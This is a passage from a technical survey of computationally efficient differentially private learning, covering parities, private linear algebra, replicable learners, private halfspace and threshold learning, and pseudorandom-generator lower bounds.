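For k = 100, α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 1, the analysis calls for 15 runs and about 430,000 examples in total, because each run must reach an error of α/5. The exponential mechanism would need about 5,800 examples. The efficient learner uses roughly 70 times as much data, but it finishes after about a billion elementary steps. The exponential mechanism would have to score all 2^100 parities, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second.

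### What near-certain success would imply

Repeating a randomised algorithm usually makes its failure probability β small with little extra work. In a private algorithm, each repetition uses up some of the privacy budget or requires new examples, which is why log(1/β) multiplies k in the parity learner's sample size. With unlimited time, a sample of order (k + log(1/β))/(εα) is enough, so log(1/β) is only added to k. The difference is a small constant factor at β = 0.05, but at β = 2^(−k) the parity learner uses order k² examples instead of order k.

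Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) show in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that no polynomial-time learner with pure privacy can close this gap completely unless RP = NP. Their argument starts from group privacy. Suppose a purely private learner gives a bad output on some dataset with probability at most β. Changing t records can raise the probability of an output that is bad for the original data to at most e^(εt)·β, which is at most √β when t ≤ ln(1/β)/(2ε). With ε = 1 and β = 2^(−100), an adversary could change any 34 records and the learner would still fail with probability below 2^(−50).

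Suppose the learner needs only n = C·ln(1/β)/(εα) examples for some constant C. The t altered records make up a fraction α/(2C) of the sample, which does not shrink as k grows. Such a learner would find a good parity even if an adversary had corrupted that fraction of the labels.

Håstad proved in 2001 that this kind of task is NP-hard. Even if some assignment satisfies 99 per cent of a system of linear equations modulo 2, finding one that satisfies 51 per cent is NP-hard, and the same holds for any constants closer to 100 and 50. To find such an assignment with the robust learner, one would draw equations from the system at random and treat each as a labelled example, where x marks the variables in the equation and the label is its right-hand side. The few equations that the best assignment violates are the examples with corrupted labels. The learner would return a parity that agrees with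 the best assignment on nearly all equations, and this parity gives an assignment that satisfies far more than 51 per cent of them.

So unless RP = NP, an efficient, purely private learner that outputs a parity needs more than log(1/β)/(εα) examples by a factor that grows without bound, though Georgiev and Hopkins do not show how fast. The known learner exceeds log(1/β)/(εα) by a factor of k when β is tiny, and their result does not rule out a learner that exceeds it by a factor of only log k. The result also requires pure privacy or an exponentially small δ. For an ordinary δ, such as one in a million, group privacy covers too few records to give robustness against a constant share of corrupted labels.

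### Parities with wrong labels

The proof relies on parities being hard to learn when some labels are wrong, even without a privacy requirement. The best-studied version of this problem is learning parity with noise, in which the errors are random. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines the task as recovering a secret string from labeled examples, where the examples are uniformly random strings and each label is wrong independently with some fixed probability below 1/2.

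Gaussian elimination fails here because it adds equations together, and their errors accumulate. If each label is wrong with probability θ, the sum of m equations is correct with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2θ)^m/2.

At θ = 0.1, the sum of 50 equations is almost useless because it is correct with probability 50.0007 per cent. If the solver instead picks k equations at random, the chance that all their labels are correct is about 2 in 10^46 for k = 1,000. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found an algorithm that takes roughly 2^(k/log k) steps, which is less than 2^k but still far from polynomial.

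Cryptographers have built several schemes on the assumption that no efficient algorithm exists, and researchers still use it to prove other problems hard. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), for example, assumes that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability.

Agnostic learning allows arbitrary labels, so it includes learning with random noise as a special case and is at least as hard. Håstad's theorem shows that agnostic learning is NP-hard if the learner must output a parity, and this result does not depend on a cryptographic assumption.

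Parities are easy to learn privately but hard to learn from noisy labels, even though both tasks call for an algorithm that does not depend too much on single examples. If 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, the private learner's selected equations would almost always contradict each other, so it would return no answer. That would keep the records private, but a noise-tolerant learner would still have to find the right parity. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues concluded that private learning and learning with noise are different problems, although statistical queries can be used for both.

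### Equations over other number systems

The privacy proof for parities uses the fact that, in arithmetic modulo 2, an independent equation removes only half of the solutions. In a field with q elements (a field is a number system with the usual four operations), an independent equation leaves only 1/q of the solutions. The same proof then requires a selection probability of about ε/(2q), so the sample grows in proportion to q. Over the real numbers the proof fails, because a solution set can be infinite and has no uniform distribution to draw from.

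*On Differentially Private Linear Algebra* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives a polynomial-time method, which works over any field, for finding a subspace that contains most of a list of vectors. The method first splits the list into linearly independent sets, using a procedure that later work calls the stable partition. The procedure scans the list from left to right and keeps each vector that is not a linear combination of those already kept. The kept vectors form the first set. The procedure then removes them from the list and repeats the scan until no vectors are left.

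Each set spans everything that was still on the list when its scan began. Each span therefore contains the next, and at most k different spans can occur. The count for a subspace V is the number of sets that span it. Removing one vector from the original list changes each count by at most 1, and the changes across all counts add up to at most 2.

For example, let a and b be two independent vectors in the plane, and let the list be a, b, a, a, b. The scans produce {a, b}, {a, b} and {a}, so the plane has count 2 and the line through a has count 1. If we delete the last b, the scans produce {a, b}, {a} and {a}, so the plane's count falls to 1 and the line's count rises to 2.

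The general bound follows from comparing the run on the full list with the run on the list without some vector u. The runs are identical until the first run keeps u during some scan. If they keep the same vectors for the rest of that scan, apart from u, the remaining lists are identical. The only difference is then that one set has lost a vector, which moves one unit of count from one span to another. Otherwise, the second run keeps a later vector w that the first run skips because u has made w redundant. The two sets then have the same span, and the remaining lists again differ in a single vector, now w instead of u. The argument repeats with w until the lists run out, so at most one set changes its span.

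Since the spans are nested, all sets of the same size span the same subspace. The private algorithm counts the sets of each size, starting at k and working down. It adds Laplace noise to each count, stops at the first noisy count that exceeds a noisy threshold of about (16/ε)·ln(100k/δ), and outputs the subspace spanned by the sets of that size. A standard analysis of such threshold tests shows that the stopping point is private. If removing one vector from the list makes a subspace disappear, that subspace had a count of only 1, so the algorithm would have output it with probability at most δ/4. The guarantee is therefore approximate privacy.

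The algorithm describes the subspace by a canonical basis, which depends only on the subspace, because publishing one of the independent sets would reveal people's records.

To solve equations, Kaplan and colleagues turn each equation a·x = c into the vector (a, −c). If one such vector is a combination of others, then any solution of the others also solves its equation. The private subspace therefore amounts to a new system of equations that can be published in place of the original. Every solution of the original system solves the new one, and with probability at least 1 − δ every solution of the new system satisfies all but

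O( (k²/ε)·log(k/δ) )

of the original equations. Some loss is unavoidable, because a single equation can make a solvable system unsolvable, and a private algorithm cannot react sharply to one equation. *Solving Linear Programs with Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the same solver as one step in handling inequalities.

The method also learns subspaces if the learner applies it to the positive examples alone.

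### The gap between k² and k

The bound has a factor of k² because there are up to k different set sizes, each size can have a count just below the threshold, and each set can contain up to k vectors. For k = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, the threshold is about 368 and the bound is about 2.4 million missed vectors. A guarantee of covering 90 per cent of the data would therefore require about 24 million vectors.

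The algorithm can lose this much on a simple dataset. The list contains 100 independent directions, of which the first occurs 30,000 times, the second 29,700, and so on down to 300 for the last. The partition then contains exactly 300 sets of every size from 100 down to 1. With high probability, no noisy count passes the threshold, and the algorithm misses nearly all of the 1.5 million vectors.

Kaplan and colleagues ask whether a smaller loss is possible, and observe that it must be at least linear in k. An algorithm that missed only about k^0.99 vectors could be used to learn subspaces with fewer examples than learning requires even without privacy.

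Moran and Yan have since reached a linear bound for the number of examples. They apply their structural exponential mechanism to the same vectors (a, −c), and show that

n = O( (k·log(1/(αεδ)) + log(1/β)) / (αε) )

equations are enough to satisfy a fraction 1 − α of them, over any field. With the parameters above and β = 0.05, their explicit bound asks for about 48,000 equations, which is 500 times fewer than 24 million. But the mechanism chooses among the subspaces that the data can span, and for a sample of this size the bound on their number is about 10^311.

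For equations over large fields and for subspaces, the best known sample size is linear in k, but the best known efficient algorithm needs a number of examples quadratic in k. Nobody has shown that this gap is necessary, whereas the limit on confidence is supported by a hardness result. A better way of choosing the subspace might remove the gap. Parities do not have this gap at a fixed confidence level, because the 2008 learner needs only linearly many examples in k.

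### The same parity from two samples

A replicable learner should return the same output when run twice with the same random coins but fresh samples. Earlier replicable parity learners were efficient only under certain distributions. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) uses the stable partition to give the first polynomial-time replicable learner for parities that works for every distribution.

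Simply computing the span of the data isn't replicable. Suppose a distribution almost always produces vectors from some subspace V, but with probability 1/n produces a vector u outside it. A sample of n vectors then misses u about 37 per cent of the time, so two samples have the same span only slightly more than half the time. Varying the sample size does not help in general, because Noivirt and colleagues construct a single distribution for which two samples almost never have the same span, at any sample size up to 2^(√k − 1).

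Their algorithm computes the stable partition and uses the shared coins to choose a random threshold from a wide range. It then outputs the largest subspace whose count reaches the threshold. Both runs output the same subspace unless the threshold falls between the two counts of some subspace. A privacy proof only had to consider changing one vector, but here the second run uses an entirely new sample. Noivirt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the counts from two samples of size n still differ by only about √n for all subspaces at once.

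To obtain a parity, the learner applies this algorithm to the examples with their labels attached as an extra coordinate. If the resulting subspace contains the vector (0, …, 0, 1), which stands for the impossible equation 0 = 1, the learner refuses. Otherwise it uses the shared coins to pick a random solution. The number of examples it needs is

n = O( k⁶·log(1/ϱ)/(ϱ²α²) + log(1/β)/α ),

where ϱ is the allowed probability that the two runs disagree. The sixth power comes from the threshold. Up to k subspaces in each run must avoid an unlucky threshold, so the range has to be about k·√n/ϱ wide. The algorithm may miss about k² times that many vectors, and this stays below αn only if n is at least of order k⁶/(ϱ²α²). For k = 100, k⁶ alone is a trillion, so the result shows what is possible in polynomial time but does not offer a practical method.

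Parities are the first class known to have an efficient replicable learner for all distributions but no efficient statistical query learner.

The replicable learner's log(1/β) term is added to the rest of its bound, because the subspace always covers enough of the sample and only generalization to new examples can fail. Georgiev and Hopkins's theorem rules out such a bound for efficient, purely private learners that output a parity, unless RP = NP. Noivirt and colleagues conclude that, if RP ≠ NP, no general polynomial-time method can turn replicable learners into purely private ones without worsening the dependence on β, even for classes that have efficient purely private learners.

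## What does it cost to learn halfspaces privately in polynomial time?

A halfspace labels a vector x with 1 if a·x ≥ w and with 0 otherwise, where a is a fixed direction and w a cut-off. Each labelled example gives a linear inequality in the unknowns a and w, just as each example of a parity gives a linear equation. Without privacy, linear programming finds a halfspace that fits all the examples in polynomial time, and about k/α examples are enough regardless of how precise the coordinates are. With privacy, the number of examples must also grow with that precision. The fast private learners need enormously more examples than the most sample-efficient ones, which are slow.

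On a grid with N points along each of k axes, an example takes b = k·log₂N bits, so an efficient learner has to run in time polynomial in k and log N.

### Thresholds and the iterated logarithm

In one dimension, a halfspace is a threshold or its mirror image. Learning thresholds over a domain of N points takes on the order of log N examples under pure privacy but only about log* N under approximate privacy. For N = 2^64, log₂N is 64 and log* N is 5.

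Most of the progress on thresholds came from a simpler task, called the interior point problem in *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (Bun, Nissim and colleagues, 2015). Given n unlabelled points on a line, the task is to output any position between the smallest and the largest. Without privacy, we could output any data point. To learn a threshold, we collect the largest positive examples and the smallest negative ones, each group a tenth of the sample, and find an interior point of this collection. A cut-off there misclassifies at most a tenth of the sample. Conversely, if we label the lower half of a dataset 1 and the upper half 0, the cut-off that an accurate proper learner returns is an interior point.

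Bun and colleagues prove the lower bound by recursion. They start from a distribution over datasets of n − 1 points on which every private algorithm fails, and construct another such distribution over datasets of n points on an exponentially longer line. Each extra example therefore lets a private algorithm handle a line that is at most exponentially longer, so n must be at least of order log* N, and no finite sample is enough for an infinite line.

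Their proof covers proper learners. Alon and colleagues extended it to improper learners in 2019, for δ below about 1/(n²·log n), and Dharangutte and Sanyal have since proved the bound for every δ up to a small constant times 1/n. The bound cannot hold once δ reaches 1/n, because the privacy definition then allows an algorithm to publish one random record, which is always an interior point.

The known sample sizes fell towards this bound from about 8^(log* N) to 2^(log* N), then (log* N)^1.5 and finally log* N, up to smaller factors. For N = 2^64, these expressions equal 32,768, 32, about 11 and 5. The first was a breakthrough in theory, but it is smaller than log₂N only when the line has more than 2^32,768 points.

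Kaplan, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Privately Learning Thresholds*, reached the exponent 1.5 with an algorithm that repeatedly shrinks the line:

1. Set aside the t smallest and t largest points, where t is roughly log(1/δ)/ε.
2. Draw a binary tree whose leaves are the N positions, and choose a random path from the root down to a node with about t points below it.
3. Replace each remaining point by the depth at which it leaves the path.
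4. Use the same method to find an interior point ℓ of these depths.
5. Privately find a node at depth ℓ with many points below it, and output its leftmost or rightmost leaf.

The depths lie between 1 and log₂N, so a line of 2^64 positions shrinks to 64, then to 6, then to 3. Step 5 works because some points leave the path before depth ℓ and others after it. The node it finds therefore has some but not all of the data below it, so one end of its range lies between two data points. The points from step 1 provide a safety margin for choosing the correct end privately.

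The algorithm never publishes the path, which would reveal a lot about the data. Kaplan and colleagues prove that, with the right random choice of path, neighbouring datasets produce nearly the same distribution over neighbouring lists of depths.

The paper describes the algorithm as computationally efficient, and a count of the nodes supports this. The tree has about 2N nodes, but each data point lies below only log₂N + 1 of them, and the algorithm can ignore the empty nodes. With 5,000 points on a line of 2^64 positions, at most 325,000 nodes contain data. The running time is therefore polynomial in log N and the number of data points, n.

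*Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant of the same algorithm with a better privacy analysis. Every level of the recursion removes a few slices of the data and computes on each slice separately. Each record belongs to at most one slice, but deleting a record can change many slices: if we cut the numbers 1, 2, 3, … into slices of fixed size and then delete the 1, every later slice shifts by one. Cohen and colleagues therefore add a random amount to the size of each slice. If the first slice happens to be one smaller when the 1 is missing, all later slices are the same as before. They show that the total privacy loss then doesn't grow with the number of slices, which reduces the required sample size to about log* N.

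The same analysis gives a polynomial-time learner for axis-aligned boxes in k dimensions. For each axis, the learner takes a slice of the positive examples at each end, finds an interior point of each slice to use as a side of the box, and deletes both slices. This takes 2k calls to the interior point algorithm and about k·log* N examples. This sample size matches the lower bound of Dharangutte and Sanyal up to logarithmic factors.

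### Halfspaces on a grid

Halfspaces that depend on a single coordinate are thresholds on that coordinate. If the coordinate can be any real number, these include the thresholds on an infinite line, which no private learner can learn for every distribution. The same is therefore true of halfspaces over the reals, even when k = 1. A private learner needs some restriction on the data, most commonly to a finite grid.

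A halfspace on a grid can cross each of the k axes at a position independent of where it crosses the others, so learning a halfspace includes learning k separate thresholds. Dharangutte and Sanyal prove that the numbers of examples needed for such independent problems add up, which gives a lower bound of order k·log* N, even for improper learners. The best previous lower bound for improper learners was k + log* N.

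Most of the learners designed to approach this bound choose the halfspace one coordinate at a time. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Private Learning of Halfspaces*, treat the examples as a system of n inequalities and define the depth of a point as the number of inequalities it satisfies. They fix the first coordinate at a value for which some choice of the remaining coordinates gives a point of high depth, then do the same for the second.

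The algorithm can avoid fast-growing sample sizes at each step only if the score of a coordinate is quasi-concave, meaning that any value between two good values is also good. Depth does not always have this property. For example, the origin satisfies both x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂ ≤ −x₁. But if the algorithm has fixed x₁ = 1, then x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1 each satisfy one inequality, while x₂ = 0 satisfies neither.

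Kaplan and colleagues fix this by giving a point the score y if it is a weighted average of points with depth at least y. This score is always quasi-concave, but it overstates the true depth. By Carathéodory's theorem, the average needs at most k + 1 points. If each of them violates at most λn inequalities, the average violates at most (k + 1)λn, because it satisfies every inequality that all of them satisfy. The algorithm must therefore aim for an error k + 1 times smaller, and it needs about k^2.5·2^(O(log* N)) examples. An earlier learner by Beimel, Moran, Nissim and Stemmer (2019), which privately finds a point deep inside the data, needed about k^4.5·2^(O(log* N)).

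Cohen and colleagues proved that an algorithm relying only on quasi-concavity cannot avoid the factor 2^(log* N). *Differentially Private Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2025) avoids it by also using the fact that a random part of the data gives nearly the same scores as the whole. The algorithm splits the data into blocks, finds the best coordinate value for each block, and outputs a private interior point of these values. The dependence on N falls to log* N, but the blocks must be large, and the sample size grows like k^5.5.

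Karni and Tsfadia (2026), in *Private Component-by-Component Learning*, reduce the power of k back to 2.5. They observe that ordinary depth is quasi-concave as long as some completion of the coordinates chosen so far satisfies every inequality. After each choice, they restore this property by relabelling a fresh part of the data with a halfspace that extends the chosen coordinates and agrees with nearly all the current labels. Each coordinate can then have an error of about α/k instead of α/k², and blocks of about k²/α examples are enough instead of k⁵/α². They alternate between two pools of data for all k steps, which adds a further factor of √k.

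| Learner | Order of the sample size | Value for k = 10, N = 2^64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential mechanism, pure privacy | k²·log N | 6,400 |
| Point deep inside the data (2019) | k^4.5·2^(log* N) | 1 million |
| Linear inequalities (2020) | k^2.5·2^(log* N) | 10,000 |
| Interior point of block solutions (2025) | k^5.5·log* N | 1.6 million |
| Relabelling after each coordinate (2026) | k^2.5·log* N | 1,600 |
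| Lower bound | k·log* N | 50 |

The values omit constants, logarithmic factors, and the accuracy and privacy parameters. The 2019 and 2020 rows assume the improved optimiser of Cohen and colleagues. By this rough estimate, the newest learner improves on the plain exponential mechanism only for k below about 160, because k^2.5 eventually outgrows k² however small log* N is.

### Are these learners efficient?

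Papers disagree about whether the 2019 learner is efficient. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) describes it as efficient, while *On Differentially Private Linear Algebra* (Kaplan and colleagues) calls both it and the 2020 method computationally inefficient.

The disagreement may come from the role of k. To compute the scores directly, an algorithm has to examine the regions into which n inequalities divide k-dimensional space. There are at most about n² regions in the plane, but there can be 3 × 10^33 when k = 10 and n = 10,000. The running time is polynomial in n for any fixed k, but exponential in k. A shortcut for large k seems unlikely, because computing a score requires choosing the best inequalities to give up, which is closely related to the NP-hard problem of finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes. These learners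 are not efficient by the usual definition, which requires time polynomial in k.

Karni and Tsfadia say that their learner may need superpolynomial time. It has to choose among the possible labellings of a sample, search the coordinate values and find good completions. They leave open whether an efficient learner can have a sample size that grows only with log* N and a small power of k.

In the plane, examining every region is practical. *Differentially Private Learning of Geometric Concepts* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to learn polygons, such as the outline of a flood from people's location reports. A convex polygon with s edges is the intersection of s halfplanes. In each round, the learner privately selects a halfplane that excludes many of the remaining negative examples and almost no positive ones, then deletes the excluded examples. The selection is fast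 because the halfplanes fall into at most about n² groups, and all halfplanes in a group classify the sample the same way. A similar method learns unions of polygons, convex or not, because triangles can cover them. The sample size is about s·log N/(αε), where s is now the total number of edges.

The same greedy method learns conjunctions from fewer examples than the method based on noisy counts. If the target combines at most s conditions on k variables, Kaplan and colleagues' learner needs about s·log k/(αε) examples and runs in polynomial time. Even when s = k, this is nearly linear in k, whereas the learner based on 2k noisy counts needs a number of examples that grows like k² under pure privacy.

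### A noisy perceptron

Before the sample-efficient methods appeared, a linear programming algorithm that Dunagan and Vempala published in 2008 already suggested that halfspaces have a fast private learner. The algorithm works with averages over violated constraints, so the conversion from statistical queries applies to it. Kaplan and colleagues mention this approach and state that the number of samples it needs is polynomial in k and log N. *On Differentially Private Linear Algebra* describes the result as folklore that had not been formally stated. In that paper, Kaplan and colleagues work out the details and extend the result to all linear programs.

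In its simplest form, the problem is to find a nonzero vector x with a_i·x ≥ 0 for every constraint i, where we may scale each a_i to length 1. The roundness ρ measures how much room the solutions leave:

ρ = max over unit vectors x of min_i a_i·x.

The perceptron starts from some x, averages the vectors of the violated constraints, adds the average to x, and repeats. Let z be the unit vector that attains the maximum. Every step raises x·z by at least ρ, so after T steps x·z is at least about ρT. The length of x is at most about √T, because each added vector points away from x. Since x·z cannot exceed the length of x, the process stops within about 1/ρ² steps.

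The private version adds Gaussian noise to each average and Laplace noise to the count of violated constraints. Like the private perceptron of Blum and colleagues, it stops once that count is small.

If ρ is tiny, the perceptron's 1/ρ² steps are too many. Between runs of the perceptron, Dunagan and Vempala's algorithm therefore stretches the space. It searches for a direction y that substantially violates few constraints, deletes those constraints, and replaces each remaining a_i by a_i + (a_i·y)y. With probability close to 1/8, this raises ρ by a factor of at least 1 + 7/(75k). Otherwise, ρ falls to no less than 1 − 1/(498k) times its previous value. After on the order of k·log(1/ρ) rounds, ρ reaches about 1/(500k), and the perceptron needs only on the order of k² further steps.

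Kaplan and colleagues prove that the private version runs in polynomial time and violates at most about k⁵/ε constraints, times powers of log(1/ρ) and other logarithms.

### When the solutions leave no room

The roundness can be zero even if a solution exists. The constraints x₁ ≤ 3 and x₁ ≥ 3, for example, leave a flat set with no interior. The algorithm of Kaplan and colleagues handles such cases as follows:

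1. Relax every constraint by the same small amount η.
2. Run the noisy perceptron on the relaxed system.
3. Among the constraints that the answer satisfies in relaxed form, find those that it violates in their original form. If there are few, stop.
4. Otherwise turn these constraints into equations, solve them with the private solver for linear equations, use the result to eliminate variables, and start again.

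If the coefficients are whole numbers of size at most U, the relaxation can be

η = 1 / (2(k + 1)·((k + 1)U)^(k+1)).

This is small enough that the relaxed system has a solution only if the original one does. It also ensures that all the constraints from step 3 can hold with equality at once, so step 4 is safe. Every return to step 1 removes at least one variable, so there are at most k rounds.

For k = 10 and U = 2^64, η is about 10^−225. A plain perceptron would need more than 10^450 steps, but the stretching depends only on log(1/η), which is about 517. An earlier private solver by Hsu, Roth, Roughgarden and Ullman (2014) lets the answer miss each constraint by a small fixed amount. Reducing that amount until most constraints hold exactly would make the solver's running time exponential.

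The known guarantee for learning halfspaces privately in polynomial time requires an enormous sample. With ε = 1, δ = 10^−6 and β = 0.05, the bound on violated constraints in one run on the relaxed system is about 6 × 10^13, even without its constant factor. Keeping these below 10 per cent of the sample would take 6 × 10^14 examples. The true requirement may be far lower, since the analysis is not meant to be tight. Kaplan and colleagues list lowering the powers of k as an open problem, and the dependence on k could at best be linear.

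### Linear programs and convex hulls

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. Without privacy, finding a point in it is trivial because any data point will do, whereas researchers have worked on linear programming for decades. Kaplan and colleagues show that an efficient private algorithm for either problem gives one for the other. Both directions use the ellipsoid method, which encloses the target in an ellipsoid and repeatedly cuts the ellipsoid through its centre.

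To find a point in the hull, the algorithm runs the private linear programming solver to look for a plane that separates the centre of the ellipsoid from the data. If the plane it returns leaves many points on the wrong side, no plane separates the two, so the centre lies in the hull and the algorithm outputs it. If only a few points are on the wrong side, the algorithm deletes them, cuts the ellipsoid along the plane and continues.

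In the other direction, the ellipsoid encloses the solutions of a linear program. If its centre violates many constraints, a point chosen privately from the convex hull of those constraints is also a constraint that the centre violates. The algorithm can use this point to cut the ellipsoid while revealing little about any one record.

The hull algorithm needs on the order of k^17 data points, times logarithmic factors. One call to the solver may violate about k^12.5 constraints, because the separating planes can leave very little room for a solution. The algorithm makes up to about k³ calls over all its rounds and restarts, and each call can delete that many points. Dividing the privacy budget among the calls adds another factor of k^1.5. For k = 10, the total is 10^17 before logarithmic factors. Learning halfspaces reduces to the hull problem, but a learner can avoid the outer loop by giving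 the inequalities directly to the linear programming solver.

### Why the size of the numbers matters

The private solver's running time depends on the number of digits in the coefficients. When Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was a longstanding open problem whether a non-private solver could avoid this dependence. Such a solver would be strongly polynomial, meaning its number of arithmetic steps would depend only on the number of variables and constraints.

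No private solver for linear programs can be strongly polynomial. Solving a linear program in one variable means finding a point that lies in many rays at once. Kaplan and colleagues note that this is at least as hard as the interior point problem, which needs at least about log* U data points. For a fixed number of constraints, every private algorithm therefore fails once U is large enough, however long it runs. A strongly polynomial algorithm would have to succeed for every U within the same number of steps.

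This argument implies only that the sample size must depend on log* U, which is about 5 for any coefficients a computer is likely to store. The fast solver's sample size grows with a power of log U, so most of that growth may be avoidable.

### Data with a margin

We can drop both the grid and the dependence on k if we instead assume that the examples are unit vectors and that some plane through the origin separates the two labels, with every example at least γ away from it. The perceptron, run as an online learner, then makes at most 1/γ² mistakes in any number of dimensions, so the Littlestone dimension is finite and private learning is possible even over the real numbers.

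A rough calculation, ignoring logarithms, gives the number of examples for a noisy perceptron. Dividing ε among 1/γ² steps means adding noise of size about 1/(εγm) to each coordinate of an average over m violated examples. The noise along the solution should stay below γ, so m has to be about 1/(εγ²). The whole noise vector should be no longer than 1, which requires m to be about √k/(εγ). A random projection to about 1/γ² coordinates roughly preserves the margin and replaces k by 1/γ², so both conditions become the same. The learner can continue as long as it mislabels more than αn examples, which suggests a sample of order

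1/(αεγ²).

For γ = α = 0.1 and ε = 1, this is 1,000 before logarithmic factors, whether k is ten or a million.

According to Karni and Tsfadia, Nguyen, Ullman and Zakynthinou gave efficient private learners for large-margin halfspaces in 2019, with sample sizes that do not depend on k. The private boosting algorithm of Bun, Carmosino and Sorrell also solves this problem efficiently. Bun and Fang have since added a private version of Winnow, an online learner that multiplies weights instead of adding vectors. They also gave an efficient private learner for decision lists that needs nearly as few examples as learning without privacy.

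A margin is a strong assumption for arbitrary grid data. Points with different labels on a fine grid may be separable only by a margin that shrinks exponentially with k, which makes 1/γ² exponentially large.

### Gaussian inputs and arbitrary labels

The learners above all assume that some halfspace fits the data perfectly. Racca and colleagues, citing a 2023 result by Tiegel, note that learning halfspaces with arbitrary labels is computationally hard even without privacy and even for improper learners. They therefore assume that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Knowing the distribution also removes the obstacle posed by thresholds on an infinite line, because a learner can fix a suitable list of cut-offs before it looks at the data. To find an interior point of Gaussian data, for instance, it can output the median of the distribution.

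Their first learner replaces halfspaces by polynomials. Under Gaussian inputs, some polynomial of degree p, of order 1/α², approximates any given halfspace with average error about α. Such a polynomial has

D = (k + p)! / (k!·p!)

coefficients, which is k^(O(1/α²)). The learner turns each input into a vector of D polynomial terms and shortens any vector that is too long, so that no single record has much influence. It then fits the coefficients to the labels by private convex optimisation. Finally it tries about 1/α cut-offs for the polynomial's value and uses the exponential mechanism to choose among the resulting classifiers.

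A second learner outputs an actual halfspace. It uses the fitted polynomial to find a subspace of dimension O(1/α⁴) that contains the direction of a nearly optimal halfspace, then covers that subspace with a finite list of candidates and privately selects one. A third learner has a weaker guarantee, an error of C·OPT + α for some constant C.

| Output | Error | Order of the sample size |
|---|---|---|
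| Any function | OPT + α | D/α² + D/(εα) |
| Halfspace | OPT + α | D/α² + D/(εα) + 1/α⁶ + 1/(εα⁵) |
| Halfspace | C·OPT + α | k/α² + k/(εα) |

In the first and third rows, the term without ε is the sample size of the non-private method, and the term with ε is the number of extra samples needed for privacy. The second term is no larger than the first when ε is at least α, which is why Racca and colleagues speak of "privacy for free". But the non-private method already needs a very large sample. For k = 100 and α = 0.1, even if the degree were exactly 1/α² = 100, D would be about 9 × 10^58. Every learner that uses only statistical queries has complexity of the form k^(O(1/α²)), with or without privacy.

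The third learner runs in time polynomial in k and 1/α. With the same k and α and ε = 1, it needs about 11,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and 1,000 of these are due to privacy. How useful it is depends on C. If the best halfspace mislabelled 5 per cent of the data and C were 10, the guarantee would allow an error of 60 per cent, which is worse than random guessing.

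## Is any class easy to learn but hard to learn privately?

Conjunctions, parities and halfspaces on a grid all have polynomial-time private learners, although some of these need impractically large amounts of data. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues asked whether every efficiently learnable class has a polynomial-time private learner. Any proof that the answer is no must rely on an unproven assumption. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) notes that hardness results for learning reasonable classes need assumptions at least as strong as P ≠ NP.

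If P equalled NP, private learning would also be fast for any class whose functions have short descriptions and are quick to evaluate. A fast algorithm could estimate how many of these functions make 0, 1, 2, … mistakes on the data, and draw one at random from those with any given number of mistakes. This is enough to sample almost exactly from the exponential mechanism.

### Point functions from a pseudorandom generator

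An early result of this kind concerned the number of examples a learner needs. A pseudorandom generator is a fast algorithm that stretches a random seed of ℓ bits into a string of b bits that no polynomial-time test can tell apart from a truly random one. In 2010, Beimel, Kasiviswanathan and Nissim used such a generator in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity for Private Learning and Private Data Release* to restrict the class of point functions. They kept the function for a string j only if the generator can output j, which leaves at most 2^ℓ functions instead of 2^b.

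With unlimited time and pure privacy, the exponential mechanism learns the thinned class properly from a sample of order

(ℓ + log(1/β))/(εα).

A polynomial-time private learner that outputs a point function needs at least order

(b + log(1/β))/ε

examples. The seed length ℓ may be any function that grows faster than log b. If b is about a million and ℓ = (log₂b)², the leading terms are 400 and a million.

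The proof turns a fast learner into a test for randomness. Given a string j, we build a dataset of n copies of j with label 1 and check whether the learner returns the point function for j. If j came from the generator, that function is the only accurate point function, so the learner returns it with probability at least 1 − β.

Now let j be truly random. By the packing argument for proper learners of point functions, a private learner with at most (b − 1)·ln 2/ε examples returns the function for j with probability at most 1/2, averaged over all 2^b strings. With β = 0.05, the test would accept at least 95 per cent of the generator's strings but at most half of the random ones, which is impossible if the generator is pseudorandom.

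The theorem has to let the learner output any point function, including those outside the thinned class. Otherwise no fast learner would exist even without privacy, because the test would almost never accept a truly random string, however many examples the learner used.

This result means that fast private learning needs more examples, but it is still possible. The exponential mechanism over all 2^b point functions is easy to sample from, because every string that does not occur in the data has the same score, and it needs only on the order of b examples for fixed accuracy and privacy.

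An improper learner avoids even this cost. The packing argument assumes that each hypothesis suits only one target, and an improper learner can output functions that suit many. Beimel and colleagues give one that works as follows:

1. With probability α/8, refuse.
2. Otherwise select each example with probability α/4, and find the point function, or the constant 0, that fits the selected examples. If nothing fits, refuse.
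3. Flip each of the 2^b labels of this function independently with probability α/8, and output the result.

For α = 0.1 and b = 64, the output labels about 2 × 10^17 strings with 1, and these hide the target's string. Including a particular example can raise the probability of a given output by a factor of at most 8/α. The learner includes that example with probability only α/4, so the overall factor stays below 4, which gives ε = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Further subsampling lowers ε. A pseudorandom function replaces the 2^b coin flips, so the output has a short description. The sample size does not depend on b.

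So a hardness result that restricts the form of the learner's output cannot answer the question of Kasiviswanathan and colleagues. A counterexample must be a class that no efficient private learner can learn, even one allowed to output any program.

### Thresholds on encrypted numbers

Bun and Zhandry built their counterexample from thresholds. The non-private rule, which returns the largest positive example, uses only the order of the numbers. The private learners also use the numbers' values, for instance to place them in a binary tree or to count the thresholds between two neighbouring numbers. If the learner sees the numbers in a form that reveals only their order, the non-private rule still works but the private methods do not.

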